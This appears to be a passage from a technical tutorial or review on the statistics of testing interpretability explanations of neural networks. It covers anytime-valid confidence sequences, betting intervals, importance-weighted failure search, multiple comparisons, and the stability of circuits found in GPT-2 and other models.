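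They calculated that about $2.5\ell$ interventions give their significance test 95% power, meaning that it detects the difference 95% of the time. Having a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once takes slightly more, about $3\ell$. For ten numbers, that is 25 and 29 interventions. A deeper or wider network with an equally rare error would need no more interventions.

Someone testing a new explanation doesn't know $p$, but they can choose the smallest error rate that matters for their purpose and calculate $n$ from that.

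### Checking the score while the test runs

These formulas assume that the tester chooses $n$ in advance. People often look at the score as results come in and stop when it looks good. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't account for this. A tester who checks it after every trial will, given enough trials, see it exclude the true value by chance.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* uses confidence sequences to solve this problem. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every trial, with a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the real average. The tester can therefore stop at any time, for any reason. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% among the trials. Trial $n$ gets

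$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2},$$

and these shares add up to $\delta$. Putting $\delta_n$ into Hoeffding's formula gives a wider margin, 0.109 after 738 trials instead of 0.05. Even an exact copy of a network, which always agrees with the original, needs 889 trials before the lower end of its interval reaches 90%.

Another version needs far fewer trials when the score varies little. Imagine a gambler who starts with one coin and bets against the claim that the real disagreement rate is $m$. Let $B_t$ be 1 if the models disagree on trial $t$ and 0 if they agree. Each trial multiplies the gambler's money by

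$$1 + \lambda_t(B_t - m),$$

where the stake $\lambda_t$ depends only on earlier trials. If the rate really is $m$, the bets are fair, and the probability that the gambler ever has 20 coins is at most 1 in 20. If the gambler does reach 20 coins, the tester can reject $m$ with 95% confidence. The interval contains every value of $m$ that the tester hasn't yet rejected.

With $m = 0.1$ and a stake of $-\tfrac12$, which bets on agreement, each agreement multiplies the money by 1.05, so 62 agreements in a row turn one coin into more than 20. The paper's procedure starts with a stake of zero and increases its size over the first few trials, so an exact copy needs 64 agreements.

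The paper applies both versions to a network that classifies handwritten digits. The explanations are simplified networks that keep some of the 512 units in one hidden layer. In each trial, the tester takes two images, swaps each retained unit between them with a fixed probability, makes the matching swap in the original network, and checks whether the two networks name the same digit. These are the results for simplified networks with 256 units:

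| How the network was simplified | Agreement, swap probability 0.1 | Trials to certify 90%, betting | Trials to certify 90%, Hoeffding | Agreement, swap probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the units that vary least | 0.990 | 64 | 1,141 | 0.689 |
| Merging units | 0.984 | 93 | 1,219 | 0.559 |
| Removing units at random | 0.954 | 249 | 3,549 | 0.521 |

The 64 trials in the first row are the minimum, so that run can't have included a disagreement. If the true agreement rate were 99%, about half of all 64-trial runs would have no disagreements.

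The number of trials also depends on how close the score is to the threshold. The network that kept only the 128 most variable units had an agreement of 0.917. Certifying 90% agreement took 4,725 trials with betting, and 10,000 weren't enough with Hoeffding's bound.

For the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, the score was the recovery after restoring sets of 3 to 13 attention heads. With betting, 102 to 118 trials were enough to certify an average recovery of at least 90% for every set. With Hoeffding's bound, the three largest sets needed 1,875 to 1,973 trials, and 2,000 weren't enough for the other two. After 2,000 trials, the margins were about 0.005 with betting and 0.07 with Hoeffding. Each trial requires running the whole model, so betting saves considerable computation.

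The betting intervals are useful only if they contain the real value often enough. The paper checks this with 500 repeated tests of one simplified digit network under each of several conditions. The intervals contained the real value in 93.0% to 100% of the tests, and met their stated level in every condition. The lowest figure came from 90% intervals, in tests that checked the interval after every ten trials and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. Under the same conditions, the 95% intervals contained the real value 96.6% of the time and the 99% intervals 99.2%. The Hoeffding intervals always contained it because they are wider than necessary.

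### Mild and severe interventions

All three simplified networks in the table passed the 90% threshold at a swap probability of 0.1 but fell far below it at 0.5, although only the intervention distribution $\Pi$ had changed. On average, a trial swaps about 26 of the 256 units at the lower probability and 128 at the higher one. With 128 swapped, the layer holds an even mixture of activations from two images, which probably no single image would produce.

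Both verdicts are correct for their own $\Pi$. The first supports using the simplified network to predict the effects of small changes, and the second counts against using it for large ones. If a report gave only "99% agreement", readers could not tell which claim the test supports.

The way disagreement is measured can also affect the score. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* compares three measures at four swap probabilities. Their intervals overlapped at probabilities up to 0.2. At 0.5, counting different answers gave a score of 0.674 and a measure based on the difference between output probabilities gave 0.578, with no overlap between their intervals. The paper recommends reporting scores for several intervention distributions, from weak to strong.

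A tester comparing two explanations should use the same inputs and interventions for both, so that much of the variation cancels out, as it does with matched random draws in simulators. In one such comparison, at a swap probability of 0.5, the estimated difference between merging units and removing them at random was 0.033. The margin of error was 0.067 with Hoeffding's bound, which is too wide to show a real difference, but 0.016 with betting, which is narrow enough.

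### Searching for failures

Trying more interventions like one that has failed is a good way to find mistakes, but it distorts the average failure rate. Suppose that 1% of interventions belong to a recognisable group that always fails. Drawing from $\Pi$ alone, a tester needs 299 trials for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If the tester instead draws 70% of trials from $\Pi$ and 30% from that group, the group makes up 30.7% of all trials, and nine are enough. But the plain average then gives a failure rate of 30.7% instead of 1%.

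To correct for this, the tester multiplies each result by a weight, $\Pi(i)/q(i)$, where $q(i)$ is the probability of drawing intervention $i$ under the new scheme. For the suspicious group, the weight is $0.01/0.307$, or about 0.033, and the weighted failure rate is again 1%. Because at least 70% of trials always come from $\Pi$, no weight can exceed $1/0.7$, or about 1.43. This limit lets *Certified Interventional Fidelity* give valid intervals even if the tester keeps changing which interventions to target.

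In the digit experiments, however, targeted sampling didn't save trials. To show that an explanation with about 55% agreement was below 70%, ordinary sampling took a median of 88 trials, and sampling that learned from earlier failures took 118. To certify 90% for an explanation with about 92% agreement, ordinary sampling took 1,217 trials and the learning sampler took 3,800. The paper describes the learning sampler as competitive for finding failures, since it beat ordinary sampling in three of five matched runs on the first task. But failures were so common in that task that they hardly needed searching for. A better test would use an explanation that fails rarely and in a recognisable way.

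### Testing many parts of a network

The more components a researcher tests, the more are likely to seem important by chance. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. If none matters for a task and the researcher tests each at the 5% level, about seven will still seem to matter. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this kind of mistake on a copy of BERT with random weights. Without a correction for the number of comparisons, some patterns in the model's activations correlated significantly with whether a film review was positive.

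The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides $\delta$ by the number of comparisons. For a margin of 0.05 on all 144 heads at once, Hoeffding's formula then requires 1,732 trials per head instead of 738.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed significance tests for whole circuits. They applied them to two circuits in compiled transformers and four that researchers had found in trained ones. Three of the tests are strict:

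- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs, with a tolerance of ten percentage points.
- **Independence.** When the circuit is disabled, how well the rest of the model does on an input should be unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
- **Minimality.** Every connection in the circuit should be necessary. To judge this, Shi and colleagues add random paths that presumably do nothing, and measure the effect of removing connections from those. Removing a necessary connection should have a larger effect than at least 90% of these removals.

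The compiled circuits passed all three tests. None of the circuits from trained models passed the equivalence test. The Mary-and-John circuit did better than GPT-2 Small on 24% of inputs, and the other three circuits did better than their models on 3–10%. Of these four circuits, only the one for continuing repeated text passed both other tests. The paper is inconsistent about the circuit for completing Python documentation, which is listed as minimal in the main text even though, according to the appendix, fewer than half of its connections stood out from the random ones.

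A circuit passes the first two tests if the researcher fails to find a difference, so collecting less data makes it easier to pass. For example, a circuit that does better than the model on 3 of 10 inputs passes the equivalence test, but one that does better on 300 of 1,000 fails, even though the proportion is the same. The data for the repeated-text circuit included only 40 passages, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real difference. A confidence interval would be more informative, because the interval would be wide if the sample were small.

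Their more lenient tests assume that a circuit fails unless the evidence shows otherwise. In one, the circuit has to be more faithful than 90% of randomly chosen circuits. With 100 random circuits, it must beat at least 96 to establish this with 95% confidence. The Mary-and-John circuit and one for comparing years passed even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's connections, so the two circuits' faithfulness is very unlikely to be due to chance. But neither is minimal, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the first and 50% from the second with little loss of faithfulness.

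They also found that the damage from disabling a circuit can be a misleading measure. When they used replacement values from altered prompts, disabling either of these two circuits did more damage than disabling the entire model.

### Circuits that change with the data

Shi and colleagues tested fixed circuits, while Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, asked whether a search would find the same circuit again with slightly different data. They made 100 new versions of each data set by drawing examples from it at random, so that some appeared several times and others not at all, and repeated the search on each version. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections the circuits shared by the number that appeared in either.

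Circuits found using samples redrawn from a single data set had an average overlap of 0.561 across three language models and three tasks. At that level, two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72. The overlap was 0.790 with newly generated data sets, so redrawing may exaggerate how much a circuit would change in a replication.

One reason for the changes is that a connection's effect differs between inputs. When the researchers measured the effects exactly in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With attribution patching, it was often larger than the mean. If the standard deviation doubles relative to the mean, it takes four times as many inputs to estimate the mean as precisely. The search keeps the connections with the highest averages, so a small change in the data can push a connection across the cut-off.

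The search settings had an even larger effect. In one version of Llama, two sets of choices for combining and replacing activations produced circuits for comparing years with 28 and 10 connections. The circuits shared only three connections but gave a different answer from the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of inputs.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 redrawn data sets. This check seems useful, but a researcher should also vary the settings, because redrawing the data alone would not have revealed the two Llama circuits. Méloux and colleagues also distinguish instability from non-identifiability. More data can reduce differences caused by a small sample, but not those caused by non-identifiability.

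### What more trials can't settle

More trials reduce estimation error, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes this error from other problems: the best explanation in the permitted class may fit badly, several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, or the score may measure something other than what the researcher claims. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* likewise presents its intervals as a way to estimate a score, not to establish whether an explanation captures the right causal structure. For the random language models that reached an IIA of 100% with a flexible map, more trials would only give a more precise estimate of a misleading score.

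In the experiment with the hidden path, a million trials that leave the unmapped variables $a$ and $b$ at 0 will produce no disagreements. The tester can correctly conclude that the explanation fails in fewer than about three in a million trials of that kind, but will not have found the path. If the tester instead sets $a$, $b$ and the middle variable by coin toss, eleven trials are enough for a 95% chance of finding it.
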